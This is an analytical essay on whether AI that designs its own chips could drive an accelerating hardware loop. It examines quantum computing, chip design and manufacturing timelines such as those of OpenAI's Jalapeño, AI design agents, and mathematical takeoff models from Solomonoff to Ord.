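In their simplified comparison, a network has about as many weights (adjustable numbers) as training examples, *n*. Training it on a classical computer for *t* passes through the data takes about *t* × *n*² steps. The quantum algorithm would take about *n* steps to load the data and then *t* × log(*n*) to train. With a trillion examples and one pass, the classical computer needs 10<sup>24</sup> steps and the quantum computer roughly 10<sup>12</sup>. Even if every quantum step took a million times as long, the quantum computer would finish a million times sooner. The formulas leave out constant factors, which could be large, but they would have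 to be very large to cancel this advantage.

The algorithm depends on quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would hold the training data in a quantum state that the computer could consult quickly. Nobody has built a large-scale QRAM, and Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that it is still an open question how to build one that is fast enough and protected against errors. The possible gain is enormous, but QRAM may prove impractical, and the algorithm might not suit the networks that developers want to train.

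Spiropulu and Neven are optimistic for other reasons too. They count at least seventy quantum algorithms that scale better than their classical counterparts, including some for optimisation, and they describe methods that don't need QRAM and might save memory or reduce communication between data centres. They also expect quantum computers to produce training data about molecules and materials that classical machines can't simulate accurately. Google's Willow processor has already performed one calculation of this kind, which can help work out the structure of molecules from magnetic resonance measurements. Spiropulu and Neven call the algorithm it ran the first AI-relevant one on which a quantum computer has outperformed classical supercomputers.

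Better simulations of materials could eventually help with designing chips, so this route might contribute to a hardware loop even if quantum computers never train a language model. But quantum computers would then be more a useful scientific instrument than a general supply of compute. Classical AI is also getting better at the same problems, and the keynote discusses whether it will take this work from quantum computers. This is uncertain because classical AI currently lacks training data on the hardest materials, and quantum experiments may supply that data.

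Spiropulu and Neven say nobody knows yet whether quantum versions of ordinary machine-learning methods work better in practice. Machine learning advances largely by trial and error, and today's quantum computers are too small to run the trials. They still predict that AI will have become quantum AI by the time the field is 100 years old. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, that would be 2056, so their prediction could come true even if quantum computers play no part in a much earlier takeoff.

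Grabowska and Gunia conclude, by contrast, that quantum technology offers no path to superintelligence. Much of their argument concerns hypercomputation, which means calculating things that no ordinary computer could, even with unlimited time and memory. They argue convincingly that quantum computers can't do this, but it is unclear why superintelligence would require it. Human engineers design chips without solving uncomputable problems, and an AI that did the same work a thousand times faster would not need to solve them either.

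Their narrower points are stronger. They note that quantum computers do not speed up computation exponentially in general, and that researchers do not expect them to solve the hardest search and optimisation problems efficiently. They also discuss reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Studies have found quadratic speedups in how quickly the AI decides what to do, but learning also depends on how many times it interacts with its environment. If it has to wait for a robot arm to move or a laboratory test to finish, deciding faster won't save much time.

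### What if the AI itself needed a quantum computer?

The discussion so far concerns a hypothetical AI that runs on ordinary chips and treats the quantum computer as something to build. A commenter on a November 2010 LessWrong post considered an AI whose own thinking required quantum hardware. Such an AI could not use most of the world's computers to run copies of itself or do its high-level reasoning. The commenter gave this as a reason to doubt that an AI could quickly spread and gain power.

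The reply was that a classical computer can simulate a quantum one, but slowly. The commenter answered that an exponential slowdown would cancel much of the gain from faster processors. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on how many qubits the AI would need. Simulating 20 qubits directly takes about 17 megabytes of memory, which any phone has. Simulating 100 directly would take more memory than anyone will ever have, so the AI would need a better simulation method. Another participant noted that nobody had proved that no such method exists.

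An AI that needed a quantum computer to run at a useful speed would face something close to the strong form of the objection, because people would have to build the computer first. But there is little reason to think intelligence requires one. Several replies in *who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for ai*, another LessWrong discussion, point out that the brain seems a poor place for quantum computing, since its signals lose their quantum properties far too quickly. Today's AI systems also run on ordinary hardware, and they write software and help design chips. Spiropulu and Neven speculate that consciousness may depend on quantum effects, but an AI would not obviously have to be conscious to design a chip.

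Quantum hardware could also make an AI harder to copy. *Quantum AGI* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) lists the no-cloning theorem among the constraints on a quantum form of general intelligence. The theorem rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. A developer could still copy the AI's program and run it from the start on another quantum computer, but could not copy the state of its qubits partway through a calculation. An AI that used a quantum computer only for occasional chemistry problems would be little affected, because the rest of it would be ordinary software.

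## How long does a new chip design take to become usable compute?

Nearly all the compute that AI developers add comes from ordinary chips, and Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own, shows how long designing one can take. It is for inference (running finished models rather than training new ones). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the start of design work to mid-2024 and the tape-out to November 2025, about sixteen months after OpenAI began hiring the team. They write for SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that OpenAI invited to its laboratory to see the chip running.

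OpenAI (2026), which developed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom, gives a much shorter figure of nine months from initial design to tape-out. The two counts probably start at different points, since hiring engineers and deciding what to build takes time too. Either would be fast. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, put the usual time to tape-out at 18 to 36 months, for a team of hundreds and at a cost of over $400 million. (They work for Verkor, a startup that builds AI agents for chip design, so they have some interest in making the usual process look slow.)

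### Before tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the work on a new chip into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. Early on, engineers compare architectures in simulation and choose one, which sets how much area each part of the chip gets and how data moves between memory and the arithmetic units. In logic design, they write code that specifies what every part does on each tick of the chip's clock. Usually only 20–30% of this code is new, because companies license standard parts such as memory controllers.

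Verification means checking that the code does what it should. Test programs feed it millions of random but legal inputs and compare the outputs with those of a reference model, while other tools try to prove mathematically that certain errors can't occur. Wong and colleagues say verification can take up to 70% of a project's effort. This caution makes sense because engineers can't patch a finished chip's circuits as they would a program.

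In physical layout, software turns the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and wires them together. The slowest signal path, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. If it is too slow, engineers may have to go back and change the logic. The figures above cover all the design stages together because the stages overlap and repeat so much that giving months for each would be misleading.

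### After tape-out

The fab first needs masks, the plates whose patterns lithography machines project onto the wafer. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set for one of the most advanced processes costs more than $30 million. The wafers then spend three to four months in the fab and go through thousands of steps, according to Wong and colleagues. For a large AI chip, packaging then usually means mounting the finished chip and stacks of fast memory side by side on a base that connects them. TSMC calls its version CoWoS.

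Shan and colleagues report that by late August 2026, nine months after Jalapeño's tape-out, OpenAI had spent three months testing actual chips. The first chips therefore arrived about six months after tape-out, and wafer processing would normally take at least half of that time.

The first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Engineers find faults or possible improvements, and a revised version needs new masks and another fabrication run, which adds months. A second version of Jalapeño, which should do about 25% more work per watt, was already in the fab in August. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says the company was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow through 2027, with most of the output coming late that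 year.

Nvidia's Rubin followed a similar timeline, although Nvidia has far more experience. It taped out in October 2025, and systems containing it started to ship ten months later, in August 2026.

Installation can be quick if the building and the power are ready. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI had built its first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days and had begun training 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI had moved into an existing factory building.

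| Step | Duration |
|---|---|
| Architecture, logic, verification and layout | Usually 18–36 months (Krishna and colleagues); 16 months for Jalapeño (Shan and colleagues) or 9 (OpenAI) |
| Masks, wafer processing and packaging | About 6 months for Jalapeño, of which wafers normally take 3–4 |
| Testing, revision and qualification | About 7 months for Jalapeño, if OpenAI keeps to its plan |
| Growth to high volume | About another year for Jalapeño |
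| Installation | About 4 months for Colossus, including fitting out the building |

### A new design or a new process?

Jalapeño needed no new factory because TSMC makes its main chip on N3P, a manufacturing process it also uses for other customers. If an AI designs a better chip for a process like this, the AI's owner still has to book capacity and wait for the wafers, but the machines are already in place.

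A new manufacturing process takes much longer. TSMC began volume production on its 3 nm process at the end of 2022 and on its 2 nm process at the end of 2025. The company works on several generations at once, so developing one takes longer than the three years between them. Forethought estimates that bringing a new technology into existing fabs takes months, and that printing a stock of new chips then takes many more months. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took longer. Construction started in 2021, and volume production began at the end of 2024.

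New lithography machines can take longer still. In 2018, Intel ordered ASML's first "high-NA" machine, which can print finer patterns. The parts began to arrive in December 2023, and Intel finished assembling them and started calibration in April 2024. The five-year wait for delivery is an extreme case because ASML was still developing the machine, but an AI that invented a better lithography machine would also have to develop it.

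So a design-capable system has a fast route and a slow one, and the fast route may offer less. Jalapeño and Rubin are about the same size and both use TSMC's 3 nm process. At peak, Jalapeño performs about 19 trillion operations per second per watt of rated power, and Rubin performs between 15 and 19 trillion, depending on its power setting. Two separate teams got fairly similar results, which suggests that the process sets much of the limit on raw arithmetic. Jalapeño's advantage in tests comes largely from keeping its arithmetic units busy, since many chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Gains of this kind stop once the units are busy all the time.

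### What AI contributes now

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known system for chip layout. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it could arrange a chip's large components in under six hours, with results as good as or better than engineers' layouts. AlphaChip learns by trial and error on many layouts before it starts on a new one. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI in chip design, lists wire length and routing congestion as AlphaChip's measures of success.

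Outsiders tried to check the result, which led to a long dispute. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, including the layout specialist Andrew Kahng, tested a version built from Google's published code and the group's own reconstruction of missing parts. The group found that an older optimisation method and a commercial tool generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped the training on earlier layouts and used far less computing power. *Nature* looked into the criticism and published an addendum in 2024 but did not retract the paper.

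The reply identifies a real weakness in the San Diego test, which didn't give AlphaChip the experience it is designed to learn from. But Google's strongest evidence comes from using AlphaChip on several generations of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and outsiders can't reproduce those results. AlphaChip probably helps, but it is unclear how much better it is than a good commercial tool. Even a perfect layout tool would speed up only one stage of the design.

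AlphaEvolve, a more recent system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to write many variants of a program and keeps the ones that do best in tests. In 2025 Google announced that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, but no one outside the company checked it. The change was small, and Google reported in its paper that the design software used at a later stage found the same saving independently.

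Mirhoseini and Goldie have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a startup that aims to use AI to design the chips that later AI will run on. In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, which shows that investors take the loop seriously but isn't evidence that it works.

OpenAI says that AI helped design the Jalapeño chip by exploring possible implementations, shortening the rounds of measurement and verification, and optimising arithmetic circuits. OpenAI told SemiAnalysis that AI had reduced the area of the chip's vector units by 8% and of its matrix engine by 10%. Vector units handle lists of numbers, and the matrix engine multiplies matrices. The savings apply only to those parts, so the whole chip shrank by a smaller percentage.

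It is hard to say how much AI helped OpenAI meet its nine-month schedule. Shan and colleagues regard the schedule as a sign that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very good team. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, found it unclear whether the two companies had used AI extensively. SemiAnalysis watched some of the performance tests in the laboratory, although OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests are evidence that the chip is good, but they don't show how much AI contributed to it.

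### Can agents carry a design all the way?

QTcore-C1, made in 2023, was the first chip manufactured from a language model's design. Researchers at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering designed it in conversation with GPT-4, steering each step. Newer systems are agents that run the design software themselves, read the results and try again.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that turned a 219-word description of a simple processor into a finished layout in twelve hours. The design's estimated clock speed was 1.48 GHz, against a target of 1.6 GHz, and the paper compares its performance to that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. Tom's Hardware describes the design as fairly straightforward by industry standards, because it has no caches (small, fast memories) and runs its instructions strictly in order.

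No fab could have manufactured this layout, because the agent used a 7 nm process model that universities created for teaching and research. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* notes that the developers tested the processor in simulation and did not manufacture it. According to daily.dev's summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, the developers estimate that a production-ready design would still take five to ten experts. Their paper also describes some odd mistakes. In one case, the agent assumed that a chip would run faster if fewer lines of its code depended on one another, as though a circuit ran its code line by line.

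Two months later, Krishna and colleagues reported a much larger design from a new version of the agent. In about 80 hours, the agent built an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units for TurboQuant, a published method for compressing a language model's working memory. This design targeted an FPGA (a programmable chip). The developers had too few servers to simulate the accelerator on long texts, so their test on a complete model covered only 64 tokens (word fragments) of context. They say the main bottleneck is now human review.

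*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, is the most thorough test so far. In it, agents modified an open-source processor that researchers had been improving for more than a decade. In each round, some agents studied detailed records of how the processor ran and proposed changes, and others wrote the changes into its code. A separate system, which the agents couldn't alter, then tested the result.

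In under a month, the agents made the processor 2.34 times faster on a standard set of programs. It did 85% more work per clock cycle, and its estimated clock speed on an old 130 nm process rose by 27%, while its area grew by a third. Some of the work looks like good engineering. One agent noticed that memory requests were waiting for each other unnecessarily, traced this to how the processor numbered them, and fixed it.

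The 2.34 figure comes with several caveats. The team spent many months developing the procedure before the final run. The agents started from a university processor that lagged well behind commercial ones, and they used techniques that other engineers had already published. The figures also come from the team's own simulations and estimates, although these covered all 30 trillion instructions of the test programs.

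The result also depended on the manufacturing process. When Cui and colleagues estimated the clock speed on a commercial 16 nm process, the new design's critical path was about 14% longer than the original's. Because the new design does 85% more work per tick, it would be roughly 1.6 times as fast as the original on that process (1.85 divided by 1.14). The agents had optimised for the 130 nm process because manufacturers keep the details of modern ones confidential. A company with access to those details could give them to its own agents, so this problem may be fairly easy to fix.

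People have begun using AI agents to tape out chips, or send finished designs for manufacture, on a small scale. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of agents and submitted a design for manufacture within five weeks. The design went on a community shuttle, a manufacturing run shared by many small projects. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents can run the whole design process for analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals and have long been hard to automate. The agents wrote most of the programs they needed as they worked.

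These successes come from systems that their developers had set up carefully. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 physical layout tasks and found that they were much better at understanding the concepts than at using the actual tools. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, says that designing a whole GPU (the kind of chip most AI runs on) from a prompt remains a distant goal. Agents can now take a simple design from idea to layout and greatly improve a moderately complex one, but neither amounts to designing a chip that Nvidia could sell.

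### The limit on the speed-up

Even if agents reach that point, the build time would still limit the gain, as Amdahl's law in computer science describes. If design takes 12 months of a 30-month cycle, instant design would shorten the cycle to 18 months, making it about 1.67 times faster.

By the same calculation, using the actual dates, Jalapeño's first deployment should come about 13 months after tape-out, and most of its output about 25 months after.

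| Case | Design | Tape-out to use | Speed-up from instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, first deployment | 16 months | 13 months | 2.2 times |
| Jalapeño, first deployment, by OpenAI's count of design time | 9 months | 13 months | 1.7 times |
| Jalapeño, most of the output | 16 months | 25 months | 1.6 times |
| Usual design time, with Rubin's time to shipping | 18–36 months | 10 months | 2.8–4.6 times |

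The speed-up looks largest for companies that were slowest at designing chips. In every row, the chips still arrive at least ten months after tape-out.

Krishna and colleagues make the less extreme prediction that teams with agents will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months. With ten months from tape-out to shipping, the total time would fall from 28–46 months to 13–16, about two to three times faster.

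Design will probably never be instant, because verification runs on today's computers. At Berkeley, each round late in the run took 41 hours, most of it spent on simulation and other testing. Simulations took twice as long by the end because the processor had grown. Growing complexity is a problem across the industry too. Wong and colleagues estimate that chips become about 50% more complex each year while designers become only about 20% more productive, so the effort per chip grows by about a quarter every year. Part of AI's contribution will therefore go into keeping schedules from getting longer.

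But the table probably understates what AI could do after tape-out, because much of that time is also spent on thinking. Better verification would mean fewer revised versions, each of which adds three to four months in the fab. Software for the new chip also takes time, and AI is already good at writing it. OpenAI says its coding agent helped to get three models that were not in the original plan for Jalapeño running well on the chip within two months. If AI cut the seven months of testing and qualification to two, Jalapeño's wait after tape-out would fall from 13 months to 8, and instant design would then make the whole cycle 3.6 times faster rather than 2.2.

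Chip companies also overlap their projects, so new chips can appear every year even if each takes two or three years. OpenAI, for example, is already well into a second generation of Jalapeño and has begun to plan a third. This overlap helps a feedback loop less than it seems to, because an AI that depends on the extra compute from one generation can't help with the next until that compute is running. By then, the company may have finished the next design without it.

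### Memory, packaging and power

A company with a finished design also has to compete for supplies. Large AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which comes from only three major manufacturers. Two of them, SK Hynix and Micron, said before the end of 2025 that they had sold all the HBM they would make in 2026. Packaging capacity is also limited. Wong and colleagues advise chip companies to tell suppliers early how many wafers and how much memory and packaging they will need, because otherwise they may not get the capacity.

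Jalapeño and Rubin both use TSMC's 3 nm wafers, the newest HBM and TSMC's advanced packaging. If those are scarce, each Jalapeño that OpenAI orders may mean one fewer chip for somebody else. In that case, the new design adds to the world's compute only to the extent that it gets more out of the same materials.

Power may be the tightest limit. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI has the money and the floor space for more chips but not the electricity. Connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it or filling it with hardware, so xAI relies heavily on its own generators at its newer site, Colossus 2.

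Better design gets more work out of each megawatt, though it can't supply more of them. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems it tested against. Replacing those chips with Jalapeños would therefore increase what a full data centre could do by 50–90% without a new power connection. The comparison somewhat overstates Jalapeño's advantage, because the Nvidia systems were from the previous generation. Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño also beats Nvidia's newer Rubin on work per megawatt, though the software for both chips is still immature. The accelerator that Krishna and colleagues' agent designed would ease the shortage of memory instead, since TurboQuant shrinks a model's working memory to less than a quarter of its size.

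More radical designs can get much more performance out of old equipment. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* describes a chip from the startup Taalas that has one language model built into its circuits. It produces 16,960 tokens per second for a single user, while an Nvidia B200 running the same model produces 353. The gap would be smaller if the test counted all the users a B200 can serve at once. TSMC makes the Taalas chip on an older 6 nm process, and it has about a quarter as many transistors as the B200. The chip is probably the best evidence that intelligence applied to design alone could yield a great deal of compute without a new factory.

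The drawback is that the chip runs a small model from 2024. Techzine points out that designing a chip and producing it at scale takes many months and often years, while developers replace their models much faster. An AI that designed such a chip for itself might be obsolete before the chip arrived. OpenAI avoided this problem by making Jalapeño general enough to run many different models, but gave up some of the possible gain.

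Jalapeño isn't built for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes. The chip could still help with training indirectly, because every unit that takes over some of the work of answering users frees Nvidia chips for training and experiments.

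## Can a hardware loop accelerate if every turn needs a factory?

On OpenAI's schedule, Jalapeño will reach its first data centres about 13 months after tape-out. The classic mathematical models of a hardware loop leave out this wait, so researchers in them have a faster chip as soon as they know how to make it.

Ord describes the simplest of these models, which he credits to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and they run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the AI researchers are working twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to four years, so computing speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

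### Three models without a factory

Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) uses a somewhat different mechanism, in which artificial researchers multiply because people keep buying computers to run them on. In the paper, *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

*dc*/*dt* = *Rx*

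*d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *Ac*

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as spending, *R*, buys new machines. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate that depends on the community's size. Solomonoff chose *A* so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. A community twice as large would halve it every two years.

For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes about 4.6 years if a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1). It takes 11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.5 years with a hundredth, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

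Solomonoff took the infinity in his equations as a sign that they had stopped working, but he still thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years very likely. He saw the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption, because it had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. Such technologies generally need new factories, but in his equations a discovery immediately lowers the price of computers, and money immediately buys more of them.

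Yudkowsky's version, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, follows the speed of the researchers. He imagined that Intel's engineers, and everybody else in the economy, were human minds running as software on Intel's own chips. Moore's law would then depend on how much time the engineers experienced. If *y* is that experienced time, in suitable units, chip speed is *e*<sup>*y*</sup>. Faster chips make more experienced time pass per calendar month, which gives

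*dy*/*dt* = *e*<sup>*y*</sup>

The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which goes to infinity at time *C*. If chips double in speed every 18 months of experienced time, *C* is 26 months. Yudkowsky describes the doublings as taking 18 months, then nine, and so on, which would add up to 36 months. His total is longer because, in the equation, every tiny improvement speeds up the engineers immediately, so the first doubling takes only 13 months. Waiting until the end of each doubling to install the new chips adds ten months to the total, even if manufacturing them takes no time.

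Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He also found it less interesting than an intelligence explosion with smarter minds, because the minds in this scenario were only faster. Hanson replied in the comments that the model was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

Yudkowsky's most important assumption here is that robotics would give the engineers sensors and manipulators as fast as their thoughts. He said that if these were the limiting resource, the equation should use their rate of progress instead. If the engineers think a thousand times faster than people, a research problem that would take people ten years takes them less than four days. But if a factory still takes a calendar year to make the next chip, they experience the wait as a thousand years.

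The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that would still give an infinity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), computers add to the world's knowledge, *W*, at a rate that depends on their total computing power, *V*. If each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, then *V* = *e*<sup>*W*</sup>, and the model is essentially Yudkowsky's. Moravec thought this too optimistic, because new discoveries often make older ones obsolete. To his surprise, *V* = *W*² also led to an infinity, while *V* = *W* gave only ordinary exponential growth. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he found that any exponent above 1 is enough, though the infinity comes later as the exponent approaches 1. An exponent of 1.01 puts it at time 100. By time 50, the quantity has already grown by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>,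 so a real process would hit some physical limit long before it reached the infinity.

In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Solomonoff had argued nearly the opposite about coordination. He expected the scientific output of one large machine to grow much faster than its size, because its parts can share all their information.

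Whoever is right about that, Moravec's *V* = *W*² also has a problem with factories. He explained the square by assuming that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Better designs can make each computer more powerful, but somebody still has to build the extra computers.

### Adding a year of manufacture

Suppose each new generation of chips is twice as fast as the last, and the first takes one year to design and one year to manufacture. An AI running on the latest chips does all the design work, so the design time halves with each generation, while manufacturing always takes a year. Four doublings take 2 + 1.5 + 1.25 + 1.125 = 5.875 years. The table compares this with a loop that has no feedback and with one like Solomonoff's in Ord's retelling, where the entire two-year cycle halves each time.

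| Doublings completed | No feedback | Only design gets faster | Design and manufacture both get faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 years | 3.5 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 4.75 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 8 years | 5.875 years | 3.75 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 12 years | just under 4 years |

In the middle case, *n* doublings take *n* years of manufacture plus at most two years of design in total. The loop speeds up for a few generations and then settles at one doubling a year. An AI that designed chips instantly from the start would need ten years for ten doublings instead of twelve, and it would never get more than two years ahead. Once design takes only a few weeks, almost all further acceleration has to come from faster manufacture. Cutting manufacture to six months would double the long-run rate of growth.

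The weak form of the objection is therefore correct for this loop, but doubling chip speed every year is still quick. It would make chips about a thousand times faster in a decade, compared with about a hundred times if speed doubled every eighteen months.

The example is also optimistic in two ways. It allows a year for each new design to reach users, which is about right with an existing manufacturing process, but designers probably can't keep doubling a chip's performance without new processes, which take much longer. It also assumes that design takes the same amount of work each time. If the work doubled with every generation, each design would still take a year, and four doublings would take the full eight years.

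### Why the curve never becomes vertical

In the models of Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Moravec, the growing quantity passes every finite level before a specific date. Mathematicians call this vertical asymptote a singularity. Ord proves that a loop cannot have one if every turn takes at least some fixed minimum time.

His argument starts from the difference between continuous and stepwise models. Let *A* be the capability of an AI system, which starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. In a continuous model, every gain immediately starts producing further gains, and *A* becomes infinite after one year. If the same rule is applied in yearly steps, *A* stays constant during each year and then increases by *A*². It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is very fast, but *A* is finite at the end of every year, because a finite number of finite gains can't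 add up to infinity.

A continuous model is often a good approximation when the steps are short. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the speaker is 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel that distance. A listener can usually ignore those steps, but a step that needs a factory lasts months or years.

Ord therefore lets the steps vary in length. He writes *T*<sub>*n*</sub> for the generation time, or length, of the *n*th step and Δ*A*<sub>*n*</sub> for the increase in capability. His theorem is that growth reaches a vertical asymptote exactly when both of these hold:

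- The generation times *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains Δ*A*<sub>1</sub> + Δ*A*<sub>2</sub> + Δ*A*<sub>3</sub> + … add up to infinity, so that capability grows without bound.

Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the loop turns infinitely many times before then, so the generation times must have a finite total. The gains must also grow without limit when added together. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, even over infinitely many turns. If both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before a fixed date.

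The first condition requires turn times to shrink fast enough that their total stays finite. Suppose the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The hundredth takes less than four days, yet the total still grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 turns to reach ten years. When the times shrink fast enough, as in Solomonoff's halving series, even adding the same fixed amount of capability each turn produces an asymptote. The shrinking time therefore matters more than the size of the improvements.

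The chip loop in the table fails the first condition. Its generation times are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years, and they never fall below one year, so their sum is infinite. But a minimum of one minute would also rule out an asymptote. A critic can use the theorem to show that computing power won't become infinite on a particular date, but hardly anyone in the field expects that. How fast growth gets depends on how long the minimum is and how much each turn adds.

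*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with equations that include an explicit delay, though its main model is of software. In its illustration, software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months. The continuous version becomes infinite in about 17 months if there is no delay, but never does with any fixed delay.

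In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with a vertical asymptote to two thousand years of world population data and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Ord's theorem gives one reason why this could never have come true, however well the curve fitted the past. Human generations have a minimum length, no matter how prosperous people become.

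### Faster than exponential, with the factory still in the loop

Growth can be faster than exponential even if every turn of the loop takes the same amount of time. The chip loop settled at one doubling a year because every generation brought the same proportional gain. Suppose each turn still takes a year, but the first doubles computing speed, the second triples it, the third quadruples it, and so on. After ten years, computing speed is about 40 million times higher, compared with 1,024 times after ten doublings, and if the pattern continues, it eventually outgrows any exponential.

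The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, says that a literal singularity would require the doubling time to shrink to zero, and that he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting one. In the loop with growing gains, the doubling time does head towards zero, falling from twelve months in the first year to about seven and a half in the second and six in the third. There is still no singularity, because each turn takes a year. Ord concludes that generation time is the quantity to watch, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report theirs. Someone who saw monthly growth rise from 10% to 20% and then 30% would know that growth was faster than exponential, but not whether it was heading for an asymptote.

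Li and colleagues calculate that the long-run growth of a delayed loop depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, the logarithm of software quality is eventually multiplied by about *r* over each delay. For illustration, they use a value of 1.386 from Chan and colleagues. If the delay were one year, the number of digits in the measure of quality would grow by about 39% a year, for example from ten to fourteen. These results are properties of the equations, and Li and colleagues say their numbers are not forecasts.

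*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds a limit on how much money and effort can help. In its model, the ratio of gain to hardness determines whether a small improvement grows or fades over successive development cycles. When the ratio is above 1, more research effort makes the improvement grow faster, up to a maximum rate of ln(ratio) divided by the delay. With a ratio of 2 and a delay of one year, the effect of an extra improvement can at most double each year, even with unlimited research effort. Faster growth requires a higher ratio or a shorter development cycle.

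An AI that finishes a chip design in a week could spend the rest of the year looking for a better one, and gains could then grow with each generation if much better designs exist. But the similar peak efficiency of Jalapeño and Rubin suggests that a manufacturing process sets a common limit, and a radical step like building a model into the circuits, as Taalas did, works only once. Ever larger proportional gains would probably need new manufacturing processes, which each take years. So for chips, faster-than-exponential growth with a fixed delay is mathematically possible but seems unlikely to last for many generations.

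### Do better minds design much better machines?

Felten makes a separate argument that would apply even if factories took no time. In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he points out that computer chess improved almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computer speed and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. He measures chess skill by Elo rating, a scale on which a player 100 points ahead is expected to win 64% of the time.

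Designing machines might be similar. If an AI's ability to improve itself rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then its intelligence at time *T* grows roughly as *T* log *T*. Between time 10 and time 100, it would increase only about twentyfold. Felten finds it very plausible, though not certain, that machine design has such steeply diminishing returns. He bases this on his knowledge of computational complexity theory, which studies how much more one can achieve with more computation. He thinks the burden of proof is on people who expect an explosion.

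Felten reports in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning. Every 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. We therefore can't tell from chess how fast a system capable of design would improve.

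The time an AI takes to design the next chip is a less ambiguous measure for a hardware loop. Doubling a chess computer's speed adds only a few dozen Elo points, but it also lets the computer play at its old strength in half the time. Similarly, with twice the compute, an AI that designs chips can do last year's design work twice as fast without becoming any smarter, or a developer can run twice as many copies of it. This is a large return on a doubling of compute, so Felten's logarithm seems to understate the gains in the design work itself.

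Felten's argument is stronger as a warning about the problems that designers have to solve. Ord notes that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going, and an AI on faster chips may not keep up with that growth. This design difficulty and the factory delay slow the loop separately. A discovery that made chips much easier to improve would remove the design difficulty but not the factory delay.

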